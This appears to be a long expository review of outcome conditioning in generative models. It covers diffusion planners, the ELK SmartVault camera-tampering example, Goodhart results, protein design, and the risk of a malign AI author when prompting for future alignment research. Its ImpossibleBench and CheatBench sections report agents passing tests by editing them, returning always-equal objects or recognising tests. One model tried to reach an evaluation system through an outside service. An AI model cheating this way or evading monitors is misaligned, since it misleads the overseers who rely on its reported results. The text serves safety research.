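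When the same language model chose the moves itself, without forecasts, only 38.3% of placements were safe. The sentences were a better test of where things would end up than of whether the arm would touch something on the way, so a robot could brush against an obstacle and still get a good score for the final arrangement. The experiment covers one kind of task in simulation, but a separate test of pushing cubes showed the same problem. In that test, *Grounded World Model* moved the right cube without disturbing unrelated objects only 51% of the time.

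### Do the route generators plan?

Diffuser and its successors plan, but mostly along routes made of pieces similar to those in their training data. Three tests support this judgement: whether their movements change suitably when the goal changes, whether they can reach goals absent from the data, and whether they can join parts of different trajectories.

The evidence is strongest for adapting to a new goal. In simulated mazes where a reference controller scores 100, Diffuser averaged 119.5 when the goal stayed in one place and 129.4 when it moved every time, without retraining. The best value-based method in the comparison fell from 47.0 to 16.9. A model that had memorised one good route could not have scored as well as Diffuser did when the goal moved.

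However, when Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary forecaster, with a standard planning program choosing the actions, it did no better than acting at random. Diffuser seems to be good at producing whole routes that resemble the recorded ones, but not at predicting what arbitrary actions would do. A system can therefore be useful for outcome conditioning and poor at action-conditioned forecasts, even though Bayes' rule connects the two in theory.

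New goals are easier to reach when they combine familiar ones. Ajay and colleagues trained Decision Diffuser on 10,000 block-stacking demonstrations, each of which met one condition, such as putting one block above another. They then asked it to put three blocks in a given order, which requires meeting two conditions at once and did not appear in any demonstration. Decision Diffuser succeeded 60.3% of the time when building one tower and 67.2% when rearranging several, slightly better than its results on single conditions. They also asked a simulated four-legged robot to run with two gaits at once, and it alternated between them. This is weaker evidence because nobody had defined what the right combination would look like.

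New kinds of obstacle are harder for planners to handle. In *GenPlan*, Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) trained planners to reach a single goal in open rooms, then tested them in mazes with several goals and closed doors. They report that earlier sequence models and diffusion planners often got stuck on these unfamiliar tasks, and that their own planner, which generates intermediate goals along with actions and keeps some randomness on purpose, did more than 10% better. They were testing rivals to their own method, but the contrast with block stacking is plausible. Putting three blocks in order combines conditions that the demonstrations had already shown one at a time, whereas the planners never had to open a door to reach a goal in an open room.

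The results on joining trajectories are mixed. Janner and colleagues trained a version of Diffuser on straight paths only, and it produced V-shaped routes by switching from one path to another where they crossed. They attribute this to the network using only nearby moments to adjust each moment of a route. Each round of denoising therefore makes neighbouring moments consistent, without requiring the whole route to match one in the training data.

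This approach often failed in harder mazes. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used recordings that each stayed within one region of a maze, with neighbouring regions overlapping by a single block. Decision Diffuser succeeded 0%, 30% and 0% of the time in three such mazes. CompDiffuser, which the paper introduces for this task, generates short segments that each depend only on the segments next to them, and it succeeded every time.

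In a harder benchmark, no recorded trip covered more than four blocks, but the test routes covered up to 30. In the largest maze, CompDiffuser got the simulated four-legged robot to its goal 65% of the time when it could make a new plan whenever the robot strayed from the old one. When the robot had to keep to its first plan, success fell to 27%.

The Trajectory Transformer also needed help joining trajectories. For mazes where the only reward comes at the goal, its builders added a separately trained estimate of how promising each action was. The combination averaged 84, compared with 63 for the method that supplied the estimate and 12 for the Decision Transformer. *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) reports that an earlier planner for robot arms couldn't join trajectories either, and that it avoided obstacles mostly because they had been present when researchers collected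 its training data.

Joining trajectories also weakens the protection that a familiar base distribution provides. Suppose some recordings show a robot safely taking a knife from a drawer, and others show it safely handing a cup to a person. A system that can join these movements may hand someone a knife blade first, which nobody demonstrated.

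## Vault cameras, software tests and designed proteins: when the outcome is only a measurement

If a camera is used only to check whether a robot has handed over a knife, the handover will count as a success even if the robot held out the blade first. Users can condition a model only through records like this camera's images, because the model has learned to predict only images, test results and documents. Hubinger and colleagues call such a condition an observation conditional. A user can specify what the camera shows, but this constrains the state of the room only as far as the image implies it.

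The same is true of text. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which people write about the world and developers collect and filter the text. Conditioning on a New York Times report that a town's road deaths fell by a fifth means conditioning on text that carries the newspaper's name. Adding the web address makes a hoax less likely, but someone can fake or mislabel an address too.

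### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. Nobody can operate all the machinery by hand, so an AI system does it. A predictor takes a camera's recent images and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge some of these forecast videos, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search then picks the actions whose forecast video the second model rates highest.

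Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or let a thief take it and leave a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens. The video then looks the same as one of a safe diamond, so it gets the same judgement.

Forecasting the image does no harm by itself. An owner who asks what the camera will show tomorrow, under the vault's usual routine, learns that it will probably show a diamond. The forecast could mislead the owner if a thief is bringing a screen, but asking doesn't make the thief more likely to come. Choosing actions for the image they produce can do harm, however, because a screen may produce the right image more reliably than any real defence.

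Suppose the camera shows a diamond on 95% of nights with the usual defences, and would do so on 99.9% with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. Anyone who chooses the option with the higher forecast will choose the picture. Outcome conditioning is safer when it covers a single night. If only one in 10,000 recorded action sequences puts up a picture, conditioning on a good image tonight hardly changes that share. But the share grows if the owner asks for a longer run of good images. The table assumes that the vault uses the same method every night and that each night is independent.

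| Nights with the diamond in view | Share of sequences that use the picture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 70% |
| 300 | 99.7% |

An owner who tries to be careful by asking for a whole year of good images therefore makes tampering almost certain.

### What a high score implies

Many measurements give a number instead of an image. Suppose that a design has a true quality V, that the measurement adds an error X, and that we see only the score U = V + X. Suppose also that V and X are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the score is 4, neither part is likelier than the other to be large, so the expected true value is 2. The general formula is

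E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Half of a high score is luck here, but a higher score still indicates a better design, and a score of 8 implies an expected true value of 4.

This can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose the measurement goes badly wrong for one design in 1,000, whatever its quality, and the error in those cases exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. The next table gives the average true value of the designs that score at or above each threshold.

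| Required score | Normal errors only | With rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 4, nearly all the high scores come from good designs, but with a threshold of 8, nearly all of them come from large errors, which happen to good and bad designs alike. Requiring a score of 20 is barely better than picking a design at random.

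Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that raising the threshold eventually brings no gain at all under these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential. For large x, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x is about twice the chance that a single error exceeds x, so an extreme total almost always comes from one extreme error.
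- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

The expected true value given a score of at least t then approaches the average of V without selection. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

They also prove a more hopeful result. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite average and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows. Then the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. Normally distributed errors meet the condition on X.

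The hopeful result depends heavily on the error being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only designs of middling quality, with V between −1 and 1, have any measurement error. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero, so the measurement looks respectable. But almost all the highest scores belong to middling designs, because large errors are much more common than designs that are truly that good. No threshold, however high, pushes the average quality of the designs that pass it above 1.

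Developers often penalize KL divergence to keep a model near its base distribution, but this can fail to solve the problem when scores are heavy-tailed. In the example with rare large errors, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A model that produced designs with such errors one time in 100 would raise its average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. A model that produced errors above a million one time in 100,000 would also gain about 20, with a divergence of only 0.0002. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the true quality stays the same.

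Such models exist mathematically, but Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a KL penalty usually wouldn't find them. They also tested two open reward models, the networks that predict human ratings in RLHF, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They searched for the text that one of these models would rate highest. If a chat model produced that text 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, and its KL divergence from the original model would be about 13.

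That is only partly reassuring, because earlier experiments found that optimising hard for a reward model's score eventually makes outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are dependent in practice, as in the example of the middling designs.

### Bright proteins and bad predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so even a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. A laboratory can test very few of them. Designers therefore train a predictor on measured proteins, then search for new sequences with high predictions. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, warn that predictors are often badly wrong far from their training data. A search for high predictions can end up there, with sequences that wouldn't fold into a working shape.

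Their remedy is outcome conditioning. They train a generative model on realistic sequences and condition it on the predicted property reaching a target:

P(sequence | target) ∝ P(sequence) × P(target | sequence)

A sequence unlike any known protein has a tiny first factor, which even a prediction of certain success may not make up for.

Almost no ordinary sequence meets an ambitious target, so their method, CbAS, raises the target in rounds. In each round it samples sequences, sets a new threshold from their predicted scores, and retrains the model on the samples, weighted by how likely each is to pass. Repeated filtering normally makes the prior matter less, as it does with language models. CbAS prevents this by multiplying each sample's weight by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the current one. A sequence that has become ten times as likely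 as it was at the start therefore counts a tenth as much.

Brookes and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins, trying to make them brighter. So that they could check the results, they fitted a model to real measurements and treated its values as the true brightness. They trained predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data and compared eight methods. The three that used no prior found sequences with high predicted brightness but much lower true brightness. CbAS reached the highest true brightness. The true values were simulated and each setting had only three runs, but the three methods without a prior failed in the way the theory predicts.

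Some of the predictors in the test were ensembles of 5 or 20 networks, whose disagreement indicates how uncertain a prediction is. Two of the three methods that went astray did so even though they took this uncertainty into account. Networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same direction, but a prior counts against a strange sequence even when every network is confident about it.

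Conditioning of this kind has since become a common way to describe protein design. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design*, a review by Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz (2025), treats many recent methods as ways of sampling sequences given a desired property. One of these, ProteinGuide, applies Bayes' rule to an existing generator without retraining it. The methods it covers have produced brighter fluorescent proteins and molecules that bind strongly to a chosen target.

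They also report that good scores are hard to find, because nobody has a reliable predictor for many properties, such as how well an enzyme speeds up a reaction. Designers often want properties that natural selection never favoured, such as extreme heat resistance, and a model trained on natural proteins gives sequences with those properties almost no probability. The prior that keeps a search away from nonsense can therefore also keep it away from the goal. Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 approaches in *Generative machine learning for protein design* and still describe achieving the intended activity as challenging.

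Newer tools can still exploit a bad score. *RosettaSearch* (2026) used language models to propose protein sequences that would maximise a computed score. The models repeated short patterns that get high confidence from structure-prediction software, added long runs of the simple amino acid alanine, and made proteins that were far too short or too long. The researchers responded with written feedback, such as telling the model that a sequence was too repetitive when over 5% of its six-letter stretches were repeats. This resembles adding clauses to a wish for the Outcome Pump, because each rule blocks a failure that someone has already seen.

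Stocco and colleagues consider it more promising to make the designed proteins in a laboratory, measure them, and train on the results. This corrects the predictor on the kinds of proteins the search produces. It should work better for proteins than for vaults, because a protein has few ways to interfere with laboratory measurements.

### Passing tests that contradict the task

Programmers check their code with unit tests, short programs that run the code on an example and compare the result with the expected answer. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often AI agents pass such tests without doing the task. They took 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench, two standard collections of coding problems, and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In the one-off version, one expected answer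 changes, so a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. In the conflicting version, the tests require both answers.

The researchers told the agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent that passes has cheated. To check the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers threw out altered tests that the original correct solution could pass, or that passed with no change to the code.

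OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote an object that counts as equal to anything, a function whose answer depends on how many times the test has called it, or code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.

These agents were trained with reinforcement learning, so the rates don't measure how a conditioned predictor would behave. The tasks do show how far an observation can differ from the result it is meant to indicate. If developers trained a model on the solutions that passed, every example from these tasks would be a cheat, and sampling more solutions would only add more cheats.

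Small changes to the setup greatly affected how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest, but o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting models hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but worsened performance on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance but stopped only the agents that cheated by editing them.

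*CheatBench*, a later paper by Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), criticises the use of impossible tasks because an agent faced with inconsistent tests may repair them and openly say so, which isn't really cheating. Its own tasks look possible, make clear that the agent should do its own work, and include a planted clue that leads to the answer. In one, the agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and a file with the coordinates is stored elsewhere on the computer.

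The cheating scores of nine current agents, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating, but not reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of them. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs but opened the file in its next step.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Phan and colleagues found that, on matched tasks, two older models came across fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports no clear trend in AISI's cybersecurity tests, though every model tested attempted to cheat. AISI thinks that a model's training techniques, and not just its capability, substantially shape how it cheats. The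 wide range among current agents in CheatBench is consistent with that.

AISI also set one impossible task through a configuration error. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation system by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert.

Forecasters who rely on such scores have a related problem. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* quotes METR as saying that none of these numbers was a robust measurement. The model had already cheated, though, and a forecast based on the wrong number wouldn't have caused more cheating.

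### More cameras, or access to what the model knows

The owner of the vault could install more cameras, which works well against independent errors. If nine devices each have an independent standard normal error, an average score of 4 implies an expected true value of 3.6, compared with 2 for a single device. If one cause shifts all nine readings by the same amount, the expected value is still 2. Tampering can be such a cause, because a search that requires good images from every camera favours plans that fool them all.

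Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors as a precaution but don't want to rely on them. They doubt that sensors would work against a sophisticated enough system, and they think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Uncertainty estimates help even less in the vault than with proteins. The protein predictor was wrong about brightness, and high uncertainty might have signaled the error. The vault's predictor can correctly predict, with high confidence, that the camera will show a diamond even if the diamond is gone. Staying near familiar actions helps in both cases, but only while those actions have a fair chance of meeting the condition. If they almost never meet it, the limit on how much harm conditioning can add becomes too loose to rule anything out.

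The remaining remedy is to extract the predictor's information about the room. To forecast the image correctly, the predictor must somehow represent that a screen will block the lens. If the owner could ask it whether the diamond would still be there and get an honest answer, the search could reject the plan. Training a model to answer such questions honestly is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

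Christiano and colleagues first consider adding a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. People would train it on situations simple enough for them to know the answers, hoping it would also answer honestly in harder ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and in those cases people can't supply correct answers to train on. If people also make mistakes in the simple cases, the human simulator fits the training data better.

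Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this worry into a theorem. It covers training methods that have no preference among systems that do equally well in training. If the evaluator who grades the answers is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, such a method may produce a system that reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will report the evaluator's beliefs.

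The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. Real training methods are more likely to produce some systems than others, even when those systems are equally good, and might favour the direct translator if translation takes less work than imitating a person. On the other hand, the proof assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. If they don't, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer to some questions.

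Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to supply some of the feedback. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault report, proposes looking for differences in how a model arrives at a prediction. A forecast that the camera will show a diamond normally depends on the diamond being there, so a forecast that depends on a screen might be detectable even if the two images are identical. But selecting plans that the detector accepts could favour plans that evade it, as with the lie detector for language models.

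Hubinger and colleagues agree that choosing actions with such a predictor would probably require some access to its latent knowledge. They ask what else people could safely do with a model that only predicts what cameras will show.

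## Asking a model for alignment research from the future

Hubinger and colleagues suggest having such a model predict documents that people would write if they had more time or better luck. Their main example is a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. A user would give the model text implying that researchers have solved the problem, then read the solution it writes. The risk is that the most likely author of such an impressive document may be an AI system rather than a person.

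### A textbook from the year 4000

Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, proposed an early prompt of this kind. It describes a world that, starting in the year 2000, bans machine learning research, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its income on alignment for 2,000 years. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on how to align superhuman AI, with proofs, and over the next century other people build machines to check the proofs. The prompt stops just before the textbook's contents, which the model then supplies. The long delay gives people time to find an answer, and the ban is meant to ensure that humans, rather than an AI, write the textbook.

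Jermyn also considered an interview with "Alice", whom the prompt introduces as the world's best alignment researcher. Given that introduction, Alice might be a real expert, an overconfident person, or an AI that plays along until it can seize power. To make overconfidence less likely, the prompt can add that she has solved 47 open problems and that three proof checkers and seven researchers have confirmed her solutions. To expose a hostile AI, Jermyn suggested describing a world where such an AI could easily take control and asking the model what people there see next. If Alice takes over, the user knows not to trust her.

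Jermyn admits that this trap would miss an AI that steers events too subtly for people to notice. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Arun Jose, 2022) describes another way to escape it. A simulated character might behave well until it sees evidence that real people are using its answers. The factors of a famous number that nobody has yet factored would be such evidence, because nobody could put them in a fake prompt.

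Jose still thought the approach might be safer than building a system that optimises for a goal, because a generative model tends to meet a condition in the most likely way. For research, that is reassuring only if the most likely way to get a solution is for good researchers to find one.

### What a title implies

Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the world that produced its text, so they expect it to infer what could have caused a document and continue the document accordingly. If a document reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about Hubinger might infer a wish to live near family, while one with the information that Hubinger grew up there might infer an earthquake instead. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a capable model could rely on simulating one author at a time, because what people write depends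 on what is happening around them.

They tried the idea on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution, as an article with that title probably would have at the time. When they presented the same title as that of a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. That looked more like a real attempt, but they couldn't tell whether it was the best the model could do.

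Putting a future date on a document does not guarantee that a model will predict the future. A model trained on text from the past may treat a paper dated 2050 as something a person wrote earlier and misdated. GPT-3.5 tended to write as if from its own time even when told otherwise. A related model often judged newspaper extracts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same extracts with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic, and it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted it again when the date was changed to 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

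Hubinger and colleagues think training could fix this. Developers could train the model on text in date order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. They could also label every document with its true date and web address. But it's unclear whether users should want this fix, because the future may contain more dangerous authors than the present.

### Chess games in 1990 and 2022

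Hubinger and colleagues argue that the better the text a user asks for, the likelier the model is to predict an AI author. They compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 must have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game had almost certainly come from a computer. They found a small example when they asked GPT-3.5 for an article on the future of AI. The article ended with a note crediting an AI writer, though they note that the model's later training may have encouraged this.

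An AI author is dangerous if it is trying to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a hostile superintelligence that publishes a false solution to alignment, so that anyone who gets the solution from a predictive model will build what it describes. A model could produce such a solution even if no such AI exists, because it only needs to assign some probability to the AI's existence, and a request for an astonishing result raises that probability. The model doesn't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a hostile superintelligence would do, and whose advice it would be unwise to follow.

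This can happen without the model itself planning anything. If the model predicts an author who plans, it will produce text that advances that author's goals, to the extent that it can imitate the author.

Forecasts with no added condition share this danger. Someone who asks what an alignment forum will publish in 2050 may get text written by a hostile AI that has taken over by then. Unlike the forecast of the vault camera's image, a forecast of a persuasive document can do harm directly, by persuading its reader. Conditioning on a brilliant solution adds to the risk because it excludes all the futures in which people still have no solution.

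### A floor under the risk

Suppose the model gives a probability p to a malign AI already existing, and suppose such an AI would be certain to produce the requested text. In a world without one, people produce the text with probability q. By Bayes' rule,

P(malign author | text) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so this is about p/(p + q). The table shows the result when p is 1 in 1,000.

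| Chance that people would produce the text | Chance of a malign author |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

In this case, conditioning adds as much harm as the earlier limit allows, because a malign AI that always fakes the text always satisfies the condition.

In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and colleagues (2022) express the argument in odds. A condition that people would meet with probability x multiplies the odds of a malign AI author by 1/x, so once x falls below p, most of the answers will come from the malign AI. Adding evidence of human authorship to the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that can fake the research can presumably fake the evidence too.

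Jokes, hoaxes and fiction complicate the calculation. Suppose 1 in 50 worlds contains a convincing fictional solution, p is again 1 in 1,000, and the probability that people find a real solution is 1 in 100,000. Then about 95% of the answers are fiction, 5% come from a malign AI and 0.05% are real. Hubinger and colleagues suggest excluding fiction by adding more observations, such as detailed technical reviews and cryptographically signed endorsements. If these worked perfectly, 99% of the remaining answers would come from the malign AI. Excluding fiction would make a malign answer more likely, just as the man with the Outcome Pump made a fatal fall more likely when he forbade explosions.

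The weakest assumption is that a malign AI would certainly produce the text. It would have to care about influencing people who run predictive models, perhaps in worlds where it doesn't exist, and know what those people will ask for. If only one malign AI in 100 would produce the text, the 9% in the table falls to about 0.1%.

A reader of Lucassen and colleagues' post proposed choosing at random among ten equally useful conditions, so that the request would be hard to guess. The reply was that this gains nothing, at least in simple cases. Suppose four useful events each have a probability of one in eight, and no two can happen together. If the user picks one at random, a malign AI guesses right a quarter of the time, so the odds of a malign AI double. Conditioning on any of the four happening, which has a probability of one half, also doubles the odds and is just as useful. The practical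 advice is to ask for the broadest condition that would be good enough.

### Ways to keep a human author

Hubinger and colleagues consider many remedies and find problems with all of them. One remedy is to describe a world where advanced AI is less likely, for instance because an earthquake has destroyed the chip factories. The prompt could even describe a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. A model could then predict what the survivors would write, and people in the real world could read it.

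Some invented numbers show how far this helps. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a malign AI appears in the next 30 years, and a 10% chance that people solve alignment in that time if none does. Conditioning on a solution then gives an 81% chance of a malign author. If we also condition on a disaster that has a 1 in 50 chance of happening and prevents anyone from building new AI, only a malign AI that already exists can still interfere. If the chance that one exists is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a malign author falls to 33%. Adding a second disaster, just as unlikely and independent of the first, raises it to 96%, because the second disaster makes the whole story less likely without removing any further risk.

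Developers could lower p by training only on text from before advanced AI seemed possible and asking for predictions up to the present, but the model would have much less data to learn from. If they train on everything and then ask about a different past, the training data contradicts the request. For example, newspapers up to 2022 contain no reports of a nuclear war in 2020, so a model trained on them might treat a prompt that describes one as fiction, or as a sign that somebody has tampered with the records.

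Another approach is to split the work into short requests and run them in parallel. Suppose alignment divides into ten independent pieces, and people have a 10% chance of solving each one soon. With p at 1 in 1,000, each answer has a 1% chance of coming from a malign AI. If those risks are independent, there is about a 9.5% chance that at least one of the ten answers comes from a malign AI. Conditioning on all ten solutions at once would be hopeless, because people would produce them all only one time in ten billion.

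However, the user must not feed one answer into the next prompt, because that describes a world in which years of research appeared overnight. This limits the method to problems that people can solve in separate pieces. The total risk also depends on whether the model or only the user is uncertain. If the model's predictions effectively settle whether malign AI exists, and only the user is unsure, then the ten answers are either all safe or all unsafe, so the overall risk stays near 1%.

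The prompt could also allow AI authors but describe a world where every laboratory uses a safe method, which would make them more likely to be trustworthy. Writing that prompt requires knowing a safe method, and people who know one could use it themselves. Hubinger and colleagues recommend this approach mainly as a backstop. They also consider removing all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict it. But the filter would have to be nearly perfect, and a malign AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.

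The most modest remedy Hubinger and colleagues propose is to ask for less. A user can write a list of requests, each less likely than the last, and stop when the answers no longer improve. Asking for more than the model can deliver makes a malign author more likely without improving the research. They hope that careful conditioning can match what a very able group could do in perhaps five years under perfect conditions. Beyond that, they think the method stops being safe, because the model has no plausible human author to predict.

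Decision Transformers should make it easier to stop at the right level, because the user enters the exact return to aim for. Hubinger and colleagues compare this use to a quantilizer. But they think the method is more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when the user is careless, because the user can just as easily enter a return far above anything in the training data.

The model may also give some probability to its training data coming from a simulation, and none of these remedies addresses that. Whoever ran such a simulation could make anything happen next, including whatever the user has conditioned on. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any prompt can solve this problem. They think it needs a change in training, along with tools for examining what the model has learned.

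### Is the gamble worth taking?

Lucassen and colleagues were more willing to take the risk of a manipulative simulation. In 2022 they called it "very low", mainly because nobody was running such simulations. They argued that researchers could accept an increase in this small risk if it reduced a larger one, such as running out of time before somebody builds a dangerous AI.

They compared conditioning on a plan's success with carrying out the plan. In the notation used here, carrying out the plan succeeds with probability q, and conditioning on its success gives a human answer with probability of about q/(p + q). If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, conditioning gives a human answer about 91% of the time, while carrying out the plan succeeds 1% of the time. Conditioning stops being worthwhile when p is one half or more, whatever the plan.

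By the same comparison, a plan that people would complete one time in 100,000 is also worth conditioning on, because a 1% chance of a human answer is better than a 0.001% chance of completing the plan. Yet 99% of the answers would then come from a malign AI. This is worthwhile only on the assumption that failing to solve alignment is no better than being deceived. Lucassen and colleagues also consider other strategies in their rule for when to stop. If another strategy has a 50% chance of success, they would never condition on anything less likely than a malign AI, which here has odds of about 1 in 1,000.

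The low risk in 2022 also depended on what people were doing, so it is weak evidence of how safe a single request would be. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a careful group's success could make matters worse, because other people could soon use equally good models carelessly. Trying a reckless prompt takes far fewer resources than training a model. For example, someone who helped build the model might ask it about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity.

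They also think that, unless the remedies help, the method works only in cases where people would have been safe anyway. Conditioning on the future is fairly safe if malign AI was never likely, but the model will tend to predict malign AI if it was.

### Do language models infer an author at all?

The argument assumes that a model compares possible explanations for a text and favors the more likely ones. One commenter on Jermyn's post asked why a model would simulate anything, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. Similarly, a language model might produce a plausible textbook from familiar phrases and arguments without representing 2,000 years of history. The result would probably be useless, but no hidden AI would have influenced it.

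Another commenter worried that a world without simulations was so odd that a deceptive AI would be a more likely explanation for it than a religious movement against computers. Jermyn replied that the model's prior comes from its training data, and asked why an AI that stages strange events should be more likely than people who do something strange. They disagreed about the ratio of p to q, and neither had measured p or q.

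The tests on GPT-3.5 partly support the sceptics, since a model that accepts snow in New York in July isn't weighing explanations very carefully. But GPT-3.5 is now several years old, and better models may make better inferences. Hubinger and colleagues never claimed to know how language models work internally. They list other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, and argue that simple mechanisms become less plausible as models get better at prediction.

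Hubinger and colleagues call it an open question whether a model trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings is still a predictor that imitates a certain kind of author. They describe two ways it could stop being one. A model that predicts people already needs some machinery for pursuing goals, and training might put that machinery in direct control of the model's output. Training might also give the model a simple goal of its own, because that might be easier to encode than a full description of the author the developers want. In either case, wording a prompt carefully would no longer determine whose work the user gets.

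Even if the model remains a predictor, training it for helpfulness could make it predict what a helpful AI would write or what an AI pretending to be helpful would write. Both would earn the same ratings, so high ratings don't show which author the model is predicting. Commercial assistants also generally describe themselves as AI, so a user who asks one for alignment research isn't asking for a human author's work.

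### When AI already writes the proofs

AI systems have since solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at some leading AI companies, so what had happened to chess by 2022 has now happened to much harder work. Jermyn's list of 47 solved problems was meant to describe a researcher of extraordinary ability, but today it might instead suggest someone who used an AI service.

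This makes an AI author more likely without necessarily making a malign one more likely. The calculation for the floor treated people as the only alternative to a malign AI. Suppose people would produce a certain proof with probability 1 in 100,000, but ordinary AI systems would produce it with probability 1 in 10. With p still at 1 in 1,000, an AI almost certainly wrote the proof, but the chance that its author is malign is only 1%, compared with 99% before.

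The same progress could also raise p. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 20 to a malign AI existing, the chance of a malign author in this example is about a third. Ordinary AI authors can also make mistakes or cheat, as the experiments with software tests showed.

Mathematics has a further safeguard, because a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs from a model, but objected that people don't know how to use such proofs to verify most of what they want from a powerful AI. They also worried about flaws in the checker. Progress in mathematics has weakened the first objection for theorems, but a claim that an AI system will behave well in the world is still hard to state as a theorem.

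These changes also weaken the case for having models predict only human authors. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that human-level research would be enough to prepare for later, stronger systems. In mathematics, at least, a model restricted to human authors would now miss results that AI systems produce when asked directly. Developers who want alignment research can have an AI assistant do it, so the assistant's character matters more than who the imagined author is.

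### Does text about bad AI make AI worse?

If a model learns from its training text what an AI author is like, stories about treacherous machines could make it behave treacherously when it plays an AI. The AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) drew attention to this hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Researchers have since tested it by changing the text that models are trained on.

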